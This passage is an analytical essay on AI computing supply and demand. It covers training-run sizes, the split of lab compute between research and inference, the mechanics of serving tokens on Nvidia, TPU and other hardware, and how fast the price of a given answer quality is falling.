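The best recent evidence on the size of training runs comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He credited algorithmic progress and said that public estimates of the company's training runs had typically been too high.

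*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic that the figure includes RL. This makes the thirtyfold claim still harder to apply to a single model. If post-training had used 30 times as much computation as pretraining, a model just under the limit would have had only about 3 × 10^24 operations of pretraining, less than a third of what Ord gives for OpenAI's models of 2024 and 2025.

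Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, so the largest may have taken more. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, probably did. He also guesses that one of the Opus models learned partly from the output of a larger model, whose training would not be counted in the Opus model's total.

Even so, 10^26 operations is very little compared with Anthropic's computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the company used the equivalent of 1.19 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 1.72 million. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 25 per cent utilisation, that fleet would perform 10^26 operations in about four days. At the low average utilisation of the RL step above, the whole run would take about a week.

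Kaplan's figure therefore undermines forecasts that base the need for data centres on ever larger training runs. It has little bearing on total demand, because it leaves out experiments, abandoned runs and all the inference for customers. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and Anthropic's spending on it supports that view. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts that spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023.

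### Research as a source of demand

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024 research and development had the larger share, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI later found the same pattern in the spending of three companies. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them, so their share of actual FLOP is lower than their share of spending. Spending better indicates whether chips are occupied, since a chip waiting for a failed job to restart is unavailable to anyone else.

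Anthropic's computing spending leans further towards research. Epoch AI, working from press reports of the company's projections, puts its 2025 spending at $4.1 billion for research computing and $2.7 billion for inference, a split of 60 to 40. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's computing bill was $8.9 billion, according to its stock-market filing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of this went to serving customers. The two sets of figures come from different kinds of accounts, so the apparent fall in the share spent on serving customers may not be real.

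These splits can be reconciled with Deloitte's figure of two thirds for inference in 2026, because that figure covers all AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped laboratories together used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. If they used 45 per cent, half of it for inference, and everyone else devoted 80 per cent to inference, the overall share would be two thirds. But Deloitte relies on a weak source, a January 2025 article by Rodrigo Liang, who ran SambaNova, a maker of inference chips.

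If the other four laboratories divide their computing roughly as OpenAI does, research and training at all five used up to about a quarter of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. AI agents are now adding to this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and run more experiments than before. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day and that the agents finish 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

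The agents' own tokens are still a modest part of total computing. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers (an invented number) and each used $2,400 of tokens a day for 250 days, they would use $1.2 billion a year at list prices, or about 2 per cent of the $50 billion it has committed to computing for 2026. At the heaviest users' rate, the figure would be $11.5 billion, or 23 per cent. The experiments that agents set up may use more computing than their tokens, because a few lines of code can occupy thousands of chips. At Anthropic, AI-driven research took about 12 per cent of research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

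A laboratory with spare chips can nearly always find another experiment to run, so companies that do a lot of research are less likely to have idle machines. Research gives them much less protection against losses, because no customer pays for an experiment and the money has to come from investors or the company's other sales. If investors became less willing to pay, a laboratory could cut its research within weeks, but its contracts for chips and data centres would continue for years.

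## How much faster inference hardware is getting

The formula for capacity represents a better chip as more FLOP/s, which is a poor measure for inference. Based on Epoch AI's figures for chip sales, Nvidia's GB300, which customers began installing in 2025, provides about 2.3 times as many rated FLOP/s per dollar as the H100 and the closely related H200. But it serves ten or more times as many tokens per dollar. Most of the difference between these two gains has to do with memory, and it is much larger in one of the two stages of inference than in the other.

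### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

In the reading stage, which engineers call prefill, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt together, so the chips use each parameter they fetch from memory for thousands of tokens. The chips' multiplication speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

During prefill, the chips also store the intermediate results that providers reuse between an agent's calls. This store is the KV cache, named after the "keys" and "values" it holds. The model also needs it within a single reply to relate each new token to earlier ones.

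In the writing stage, called decode, the chips must read the parameters and the conversation's KV cache for every token, but they do very little arithmetic on this data. Memory bandwidth therefore limits the speed of decode, and the arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

Providers get round this by batching users' requests into shared passes, as Huang described. The hardware must still read each user's KV cache separately, so each pass takes longer as users join. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports an example published in November 2026 by MLCommons, the industry body that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. With 1,536 requests at once, Nvidia's newest 72-chip system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, generated about 48,900 tokens a second, or 32 for each user. With five requests, the same type of system generated 804, or 161 for each user. Serving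 1,536 requests gave 61 times the output at a fifth of the speed for each user, but one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token, compared with a fifth of a second when there were five.

A claim that one chip produces several times as many tokens as another means little unless it includes the speed at which each user receives tokens.

### How many tokens a rack can produce

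Epoch AI worked through a full example in May 2026, using Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, because it sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. With hundreds of users, the chips have to read nearly every expert at each step. The hardware is a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips linked fast enough to work as one machine. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

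At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the 1,000 passes for a reply take about 870 milliseconds however many users share them. Each user's KV cache is about 280 megabytes, and reading it 1,000 times adds half a millisecond. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond per user for the prompt and half a millisecond for the reply. For B users:

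memory time = 869 ms + 0.5 ms × B

arithmetic time = 1.5 ms × B

The rack can do both kinds of work at once, by reading new prompts while it writes other people's replies, so the total time is whichever of the two is longer. They are equal at 869 users. These formulas give the following results:

| Users at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens for each | Limited by | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
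|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 s | memory | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 400 | 1.07 s | memory | 374,000 | 940 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | both | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 s | arithmetic | 667,000 | 330 |

Up to 869 users, each additional user adds a lot to the rack's total output and slows the others only a little. Beyond that, more users slow everyone down without raising total output.

Real racks are slower than the theory predicts. Epoch AI's more detailed version of the calculation gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second. Its researchers compared their calculations with 111 test runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and found that the theory overestimated the results fivefold on average, though by less at high throughput. The fit was best when they assumed that the chips reach 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their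 rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds at each step. These corrections lower the estimate for the rack to about 400,000 tokens a second. That figure is partly an extrapolation, because the largest tests of this AI model used far fewer than 72 chips.

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks by the end of 2025. At 400,000 tokens a second each, they could together generate 10.8 billion tokens a second. Another 21,000 racks of GB300 chips, which can do 50 per cent more four-bit arithmetic per second, bring the total to about 20 billion. All these chips, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in FLOP/s.

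The total drops to 6 billion if each request has 25,000 input tokens, and to 500 million if it has 128,000. One reason is that Epoch AI counts only output, so a longer prompt means more work for the same 1,000 output tokens. The other is that the work of attention, which compares each token with the ones before it, grows with the square of the prompt's length. Reading 8,000 tokens takes a millisecond, with about 0.7 spent passing them through the parameters and about 0.3 on attention. With 16 times as many tokens, the parameter step takes 16 times as long, or 11 milliseconds, while attention takes 256 times as long, or 77 milliseconds. This rough extrapolation makes long prompts look somewhat worse than in Epoch AI's full model, where output falls 40-fold.

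But the low figure is probably too pessimistic for agents. Epoch AI assumed that the rack reads all 128,000 tokens of every request from scratch, whereas an agent's prompt mostly repeats its previous one. For *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) recorded SemiAnalysis staff using the coding agent Claude Code and replayed the sessions on different chips. A typical request to the model DeepSeek V4 Pro had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, but the chips could take more than 95 per cent of the context from the cache.

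Caching replaces computation with storage, so memory size becomes important. An eight-chip B300 server has 50 per cent more fast memory than an eight-chip B200 server. The model's parameters take up the same space on both, which left room for 43 million tokens of context on the B300 server and 22 million on the B200 server. While running 384 sessions, the B300 server had 91 per cent of the context it needed in fast memory. The B200 server had 73 per cent while running only 196 sessions, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

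### Where the gains come from

Serving each user faster does not by itself free capacity, and it can use capacity up. Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 ran about 2.5 times as fast as the normal service for 6 to 12 times the price. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) explain in *InferenceX v2* that this needs no special hardware, only fewer users sharing each pass through the model. Hardware gains free capacity when the same money or power yields more tokens at the speed customers want.

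| Source of gain | Speed per user | Throughput per dollar | Throughput per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision numbers | higher | higher | higher |
| More memory bandwidth | higher | higher, less the cost of the memory | higher |
| Racks of 72 linked chips | little change at the top speeds | up to 4 times higher at moderate speeds | higher at moderate speeds |
| Speculative decoding | higher | higher, but less so in large batches | higher, but less so in large batches |
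| Chips that hold the model in on-chip memory (Cerebras, Groq) | much higher | not settled | not settled |
| Google's TPUs | similar | up to 1.5 times higher with 8-bit numbers | not settled |

**Precision.** Halving the number of bits per parameter halves the data the chips have to move and roughly doubles the arithmetic they can do. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) reports that each chip in the best GB300 set-up produced 17 times as many tokens as one in the best H100 set-up when both used 8-bit numbers. With 4-bit numbers, which the H100 does not support natively, the GB300 produced 32 times as many. There is little room to reduce precision further. Rubin chips add a format of about 3.1 bits, which would shrink the 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 by roughly a quarter, from about 1,490 gigabytes to 1,090. Lower precision can also reduce accuracy, although Patel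 and colleagues found only a very slight loss when DeepSeek R1 went from 8 bits to 4.

Memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, and Rubin has 2.8 times as much as the GB300. In Epoch AI's example, that would cut the time to read the parameters once from 0.87 milliseconds to 0.31. A single user would see a smaller speedup, because memory latency, the wait before data start to arrive, has not improved, and the 5-millisecond delay that Epoch AI found at each step is already longer than that read.

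**Larger racks.** Older servers link 8 chips closely, while Nvidia's NVL72 racks link 72. The chips in a large group can divide the model's experts among themselves and share a single copy of the model, instead of each small group holding and reading its own. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5/5.1 · Performance per Dollar* compares B300 servers with GB300 racks, which use chips of the same generation at nearly the same hourly cost ($2.26 and $2.31 per chip). At two moderate speeds per user, the rack's tokens cost about a quarter as much (6.1 cents per million against 24.2, and 8.6 against 35.8). At the highest speed the rack's advantage shrank to 36.4 cents against 49.1, because so few users were sharing the hardware that most of the extra chips brought no benefit. The advantage is also less reliable for agents. On long coding sessions with the model MiniMax M3, Quilici and colleagues found the 8-chip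 servers cheaper than the racks, partly because the software that directs requests to the right cache was a bottleneck.

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. When the guesses are right, the chips produce several tokens for each read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about threefold for decode and 1.6- to 2-fold overall, since the method doesn't speed up prefill. The gain shrinks in large batches, where the chips have less spare computing capacity for checking. In one of SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek R1, a version that builds the guessing into the main model cut the cost from 25.1 to 5.7 cents per million tokens.

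Speculative decoding is software, so it also speeds up chips that are already installed, and data centre owners can gain capacity without buying anything. Nishball and colleagues report that the same B300 chip produced about 1,000 tokens a second without three such serving-software techniques and 14,000 with them. Comparing a new chip running current software with an old chip running last year's software therefore attributes some of the software's gains to the hardware.

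Cerebras and Groq make inference chips that hold a model's parameters in memory on the chip itself. This memory is much faster than the separate memory stacks that Nvidia's main chips use, but its capacity is small, so a large model needs a lot of silicon. The design suits customers who will pay for speed, but it is unclear whether it produces more tokens per dollar in ordinary service. Nvidia now offers a rack of Groq chips, the Groq 3 LPX, but Tech Jack Solutions notes that the performance figures for it and for the Rubin platform came from Nvidia and had not been independently tested. Software can also narrow the speed gap between these designs and Nvidia's main chips. SemiAnalysis verified that a program called TileRT reached 500 tokens a second per user on ordinary B200 chips, about three times as fast as GB300 racks with conventional software.

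The evidence for Google's TPUs is better, though they are general AI chips that also do training. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports the first outside tests of the seventh generation, Ironwood. At 20 tokens a second per user, an Ironwood chip produced only 5 per cent more tokens than a B200 but 50 per cent more per dollar, almost entirely because of its lower price. At 100 tokens a second, its tokens cost 18.1 cents per million, against 22.2 for the B200. The tests used 8-bit numbers, and Nvidia keeps its lead with 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process natively.

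Other companies are splitting the two stages between different chips. In September 2025 Nvidia announced the Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with a lot of computing power and relatively little memory bandwidth. In *Another Giant Leap*, Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) expected this design to lower the cost of serving. OpenAI has designed its own chip, Jalapeño, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* describes benchmarks in which it beats Nvidia's GB300.

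### Nvidia's multiples and independent tests

Nvidia usually states its gains as "up to" a large number. In early 2026 it advertised up to 50 times better performance and 35 times lower cost for the GB300 than for the Hopper generation, citing SemiAnalysis's data. Using the same benchmark, Patel and colleagues found that Blackwell chips gave 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper chips at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. The advertised cost saving is therefore real at some speeds. But a Hopper chip can hardly serve a large model at 116 tokens a second, and the ratio can become almost arbitrarily large when one chip is near its limit. Several leading models run at 30 to 60 tokens a second, where the gain is closer to 10-fold. Quilici and colleagues found a similar gain on agents' coding sessions with the model Qwen3.5, where the B300 was 12 times better per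 dollar than the H100.

(SemiAnalysis depends on Nvidia and other makers for early access to hardware. Its benchmark code is open, though, and its analysts have criticised Nvidia's comparisons.)

In July 2026 the neocloud CoreWeave reported ten times as many tokens per megawatt from a Rubin rack as from a GB200 rack. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, showed that this figure came from a single speed, about 150 tokens a second per user, and from GB200 results with year-old software. Against a GB300 rack with software from July 2026, Rubin's lead was about twofold up to 100 tokens a second, fourfold around 200 and 5.4-fold at 300, a speed the GB300 could barely reach.

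Rubin also costs more. Ibarra and colleagues put its total cost of ownership at $3.57 an hour per chip, compared with $1.84 for the GB200 and $2.36 for the GB300. Even so, Rubin's tokens cost about two-thirds as much as the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and a third as much from 200 to 250. CoreWeave took the measurements on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them.

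The gain was smaller in MLPerf's September round, where Rubin was 95 per cent faster than the GB300, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). If that compares equal numbers of chips, Rubin is only about 30 per cent faster per dollar, at SemiAnalysis's costs, and about 20 per cent faster per watt, because a Rubin chip is rated at 2,300 watts and a GB300 chip at 1,400. Software for new chips usually improves a good deal in the first year, so both gains should rise.

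Nvidia reports much larger gains for agents. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* puts Rubin at up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on the AgentX sessions, but Nvidia measured this itself and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports a gain of more than tenfold per watt on MLPerf's new test of agent work. A larger gain for agents is plausible because long sessions depend on the size and bandwidth of memory, where Rubin improved most. Ibarra and colleagues had also expected it. The MLPerf figure is the better evidence because MLCommons sets the rules and publishes results at every level of load. But "more than tenfold" is again the most favourable comparison, and the gain is probably smaller at the speeds most customers get.

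We need release dates to turn these results into yearly rates. The H100 went on sale in late 2022, the GB300 racks followed about three years later, and Rubin arrived about a year after that.

| | Per chip | Per dollar | Per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB300, about three years | 17 to 32 times | 10 to 19 times | up to 15 times |
| The same, as a yearly rate | 2.6 to 3.2 | 2.2 to 2.7 | up to 2.5 |
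| GB300 to Rubin, about one year | about 2 | 1.3 or more | 1.2 to 4 |

The per-dollar figures in the first row are based on Nishball and colleagues' estimate that a GB300 costs about 70 per cent more to own and run than an H100. The per-watt figure is Nvidia's, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last row leaves out Nvidia's claims for agents.

The rate of improvement from the H100 to the GB300 is unlikely to last. Part of it came from linking 72 chips instead of 8 and from halving precision from 8 bits to 4, and Nvidia can't often repeat either change at the same scale. Even if the rate did last, cheaper hardware alone would take five or six years to offset Schmidt's hundredfold increase. Most of the tenfold yearly fall in cost that Trask cites must therefore come from sources other than new chips, such as smaller models and better software.

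### How fast the world's capacity is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the world's inference capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, for a model of fixed size and requests of fixed length. The total FLOP/s of installed chips grows at that rate, and it limits inference capacity in the long run because total memory bandwidth grows faster, by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI modelled short and long requests separately and found little difference. Using a longer record, Emberson estimates similar growth in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, with total AI computing capacity growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

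Two other findings from Epoch AI allow a rough split of the 3.4-fold growth between more chips and better ones, which Epoch AI does not itself provide. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing grew about fourfold a year, which implies that computing per watt rose about 1.3-fold a year. In the leading AI supercomputers, performance grew 2.5-fold a year while power doubled, so performance per watt rose 1.25-fold. If hardware worldwide improved at about this rate, the 3.4-fold growth came from 2.6 times as much hardware, measured in watts, and 1.3 times as much computing per watt. Building more hardware then accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Counting chips instead of watts would attribute more of the growth to better chips, because each new chip draws more power than the one it replaces.

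In a newer estimate, better hardware accounts for much more of the growth. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that rates chips on memory and chip-to-chip links as well as arithmetic. Li then applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for agents' work had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. Assuming the same factor of 1.3 for arithmetic per watt, the amount of hardware doubled and its quality for this kind of work rose 2.3-fold, so better chips would account for slightly more than half of the growth.

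If builders ran short of power or money and stopped opening new sites, capacity would grow slowly under the older estimate, but Li's estimate implies that owners could still add a great deal of capacity for agents by putting new chips into existing buildings.

If supply grows 3.4-fold a year, it will be 39 times larger after three years. If it grows 4.6-fold a year, it will be 97 times larger. Epoch AI's rough proxies for token demand have lately been rising faster, at about tenfold a year.

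## How better models and software cut the computation per answer

Better models and software reduce the number of operations needed for an answer of the same quality, whatever chip they run on. They do this by lowering FLOP per token, tokens per task or both. Faster chips instead perform more operations for the same money.

### Four ways to save computation

Many recent models, including Kimi K2.6, are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* includes K2 Horizon 375B A23B, whose name indicates 375 billion parameters in total and 23 billion active for each token. It needs about 2 × 23 = 46 billion FLOP per token, whereas a "dense" model of the same size, which uses every parameter, would need 2 × 375 = 750 billion. The saving at equal quality is less than 16-fold, because a dense model could probably match K2 Horizon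 with fewer than 375 billion parameters. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models on GPQA-Diamond and found that mixtures of experts were mostly the cheapest way to get high scores, while dense models were cheapest for low ones. The mixtures also tended to be newer, which may explain part of their lead.

In distillation, a large model writes worked answers and the developer trains a small model to imitate them. If a model that uses 8 billion parameters per token learns to do the work of one that uses 32 billion, each token takes 16 billion FLOP instead of 64 billion. However, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that below some size a model probably can't be a good general agent.

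In the earlier agent example, caching cut the input to process at each call from 25,000 tokens to 2,000.

Routing means sending easy requests to a cheaper model. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reports that mid-tier models offer 90 per cent of the capability of flagship models at a sixth of the cost. If a company sends 80 of every 100 requests to such a model, it pays the price of about 33 flagship requests (20 + 80/6) for all 100.

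Caching and routing mostly reduce computation once. A company that already caches all its repeated text can't make the same saving again next year. Distillation can keep reducing computation for longer, because each new large model can be used to train better small ones.

### How fast the price of a given quality falls

Outsiders can't count the operations behind an answer from a closed model, so researchers track prices instead. Epoch AI's best-known estimate comes from *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025). At each date, Epoch AI found the cheapest model that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks, then fitted a trend to the prices. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50-fold.

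Much of this spread comes from mixing price trends measured over years with trends measured over months. In Epoch AI's data, matching GPT-3 on a general-knowledge test cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and 7 cents in October 2024, a fall of about tenfold a year. Matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA-Diamond cost $6 in June 2024 and 18 cents in February 2025. That 33-fold fall took under eight months, a rate of roughly 250-fold a year. The fastest trends all began after January 2024, and a trend needed only four models to qualify.

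Epoch AI also left out reasoning models, because they write so many tokens that their price per token is misleading. It has since called the estimate less than ideal evidence, partly for this reason and partly because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. It now suggests a fall of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got the same range for April 2024 to November 2025 by pricing all the tokens a model used on a benchmark.

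The newest estimate is somewhat higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost per question fell 13-fold a year on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. OpenAI's o3 scored 75 per cent on GPQA-Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. Costs fall at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a level of performance, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, savings in computation account for the smallest share of the fall when prices are falling fastest.

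CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* reports that costs fell thirtyfold in the year to August 2026, based on Artificial Analysis's cost per task. This suggests the decline sped up in 2026, but the figure comes from a single index.

A sixfold yearly gain in "algorithmic efficiency" often appears beside these figures, but it measures savings in training computation rather than computation per answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much less computation developers need each year to train a model to a given capability. It put 179 models on a single scale of capability and used three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training computation when the method stays the same. It attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better methods. On this scale, better methods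 added 0.297 points a year, and multiplying training computation by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points, so the yearly saving is e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The three Llama families gave very different results, and the full range runs from a factor of 1 (no saving) to 50.

A rule of thumb that Gundlach and colleagues use can convert this into computation per answer. A model's parameter count, and with it the FLOP per token, grows roughly with the square root of its training computation. If training computation falls sixfold a year, FLOP per token should fall by a factor of about √6, or 2.4, a year.

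### Efficiency, margins and competition

An answer's price can fall because the answer takes less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They treated the fall in open-weight prices as technical progress, because anyone can run an open-weight model and so its sellers can't charge much more than their costs. They treated any faster fall among all models as the effect of competition. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30 per cent a year.

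| Yearly fall in price at fixed performance | GPQA-Diamond | Mock AIME mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| From competition | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| From cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| From better models and software | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The totals differ by more than a factor of two, but the software component is about the same in both columns. It is also close to the 2.4 derived from Ho's estimate, although that figure excludes serving software and changes in answer length.

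The hardware figure of 1.4 may be too low. From the H100 to the GB300, tokens per dollar rose 2.2- to 2.7-fold a year, partly because of better serving software. If hardware improved that quickly, models and software would account for only about a twofold gain a year. But Nvidia's customers began installing the GB300 only towards the end of the period, so the yearly gain from models and software was probably between twofold and threefold.

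Competition alone can lower prices a lot. *Prices Tumble*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that DeepSeek cut the price of its V2 model to $0.14 per million input tokens in 2024. Alibaba and ByteDance then cut their own prices, and Baidu made two models free, though running them still took computation. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money, so part of the fall in prices is a subsidy.

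Prices can also understate savings in computation. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, but the cost fell only threefold because each token was nearly three times as expensive. As with GPT-6 Astra, the higher price may reflect a larger model, a higher margin or both, so computation fell by a factor of between three and almost nine.

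### DeepSeek and the first test of the argument

Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent on 27 January 2025, wiping nearly $600 billion off its market value in a day, as investors reacted to the idle-capacity argument. The fall followed DeepSeek's release of R1, a reasoning model built on its V3 model. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run took 2.8 million chip hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but it was far below what people believed American laboratories were spending. Nvidia called R1 an excellent advance and said that running such models still takes large numbers of its chips.

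Analysts who follow data centres were calmer. Construction Dive, a trade news site, quoted Victor Leung of the rating agency Morningstar DBRS, who thought such efficiency gains were to be expected. He said they could moderate demand for data centres over the longer term, but might also steady the industry by reducing the risk of a bubble bursting. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC did not expect the largest companies to pull back from a race he called "existential" for them, but he had "a nagging worry" about a temporary glut like the one in fibre networks after the dot-com boom. The investor Gabriel Kra said some new companies in the power industry were relying on expensive contracts with hyperscalers, and that those contracts would be in doubt if growth in AI's electricity use suddenly fell by a factor of five or ten.

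In the weeks after R1's release, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet still announced plans for a combined $325 billion of capital spending in 2025, 46 per cent more than in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled during 2025, and that companies installed 2.7 times as much new capacity as the year before. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), hyperscalers' capital spending had quadrupled by June 2026 since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, in line with an earlier projection.

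The arrival of a cheaper model therefore did not make buyers cancel their orders. This is weaker evidence against idle capacity, because companies that were overbuilding would also have kept building. R1 was also an imperfect test of how cheaper models affect demand. It lowered the cost of a capable model, but its long chains of reasoning raised the number of tokens per answer, which is what Nvidia was counting on.

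### Savings on chips already in place

The best argument for a glut relies more on software than on chips, because a company can load a better model onto its existing chips within days. If the computation needed per answer fell by two-thirds each year, today's data centres could produce 27 times as many answers of today's quality after three years, without any new chips. Computing capacity is also growing 3.4-fold a year, so the supply of such answers would grow about tenfold a year, or sevenfold if the computation per answer only halved each year. The tenfold figure matches the recent growth in Epoch AI's proxies for token demand, while growth in hardware alone would fall short of it.

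Better serving software helps new chips much more than old ones. In Patel and colleagues' tests with DeepSeek R1, the output of Nvidia's B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026 as engineers improved its software. The output of a server with the older H200 didn't change over the same period, because its software was already close to the chip's theoretical limit. Owners of older chips must therefore get most of their future gains from better models.

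The threefold figure also comes from exam questions. There is very little evidence on coding agents, which use far more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from only 13 data points that the price of a given score on SWE-bench Verified fell 4.7-fold a year. Their 90 per cent confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly 50 per cent a year.

### Whether users stay at the same quality

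These savings hold only if people keep asking for the same quality of answer. If they move to the best new model each time, they may use as much computation as before. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model of the day on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose. Developers had put the savings into larger models and longer reasoning.

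In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found a similar split by tier, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but showing almost no trend for flagships. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put the average cost of a task on its Intelligence Index at $1.78 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $3.25 for Claude Fable 5, which scored four points higher. The Decoder calculated that, in some regions, a company's monthly bill for heavy use of Fable 5 could pay for experienced developers. But Claude Opus 5 soon beat Fable 5 by a point at a lower cost per task, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports.

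These figures describe the models that AI companies offer, but many customers choose cheaper ones. Tunguz found that about 84 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use models from many companies, came from models behind the state of the art. That share held steady while the major laboratories released about 20 models a month. The six models that produced most of these tokens had about 77 per cent of the frontier's performance, at 2.5 per cent of Fable 5's cost. Companies can choose open-weight models without falling far behind, since Epoch AI found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026.

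OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, because the service is built for comparing models. But even those who choose cheap models are moving to better ones, some way behind the frontier. Tunguz also reports that the best models had improved by two-thirds since November 2025. If both of his figures use the same scale, the cheap models people now choose are about 1.3 times as good as the best model of that month (0.77 × 1.67).

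Cheap models account for 84 per cent of tokens, but most of the spending may still go to expensive ones. If the other 16 per cent of tokens all cost as much as Fable 5's, they would make up nearly 90 per cent of spending. Their share of computation is probably smaller, because flagship prices include higher margins, but a minority of users running frontier models could still use a large part of the hardware.

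A shortage of chips could also push users to cheaper models, so a move to them isn't always a sign of spare capacity. Epoch AI expects that if demand keeps outgrowing supply, the price of the best models will rise and everyday users will shift to smaller ones.

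## Whether cheaper computation raises total demand

If better chips and models cut the hardware needed for each answer to a quarter, machines go idle only if customers buy less than four times as many answers. How many more they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

### The break-even elasticity

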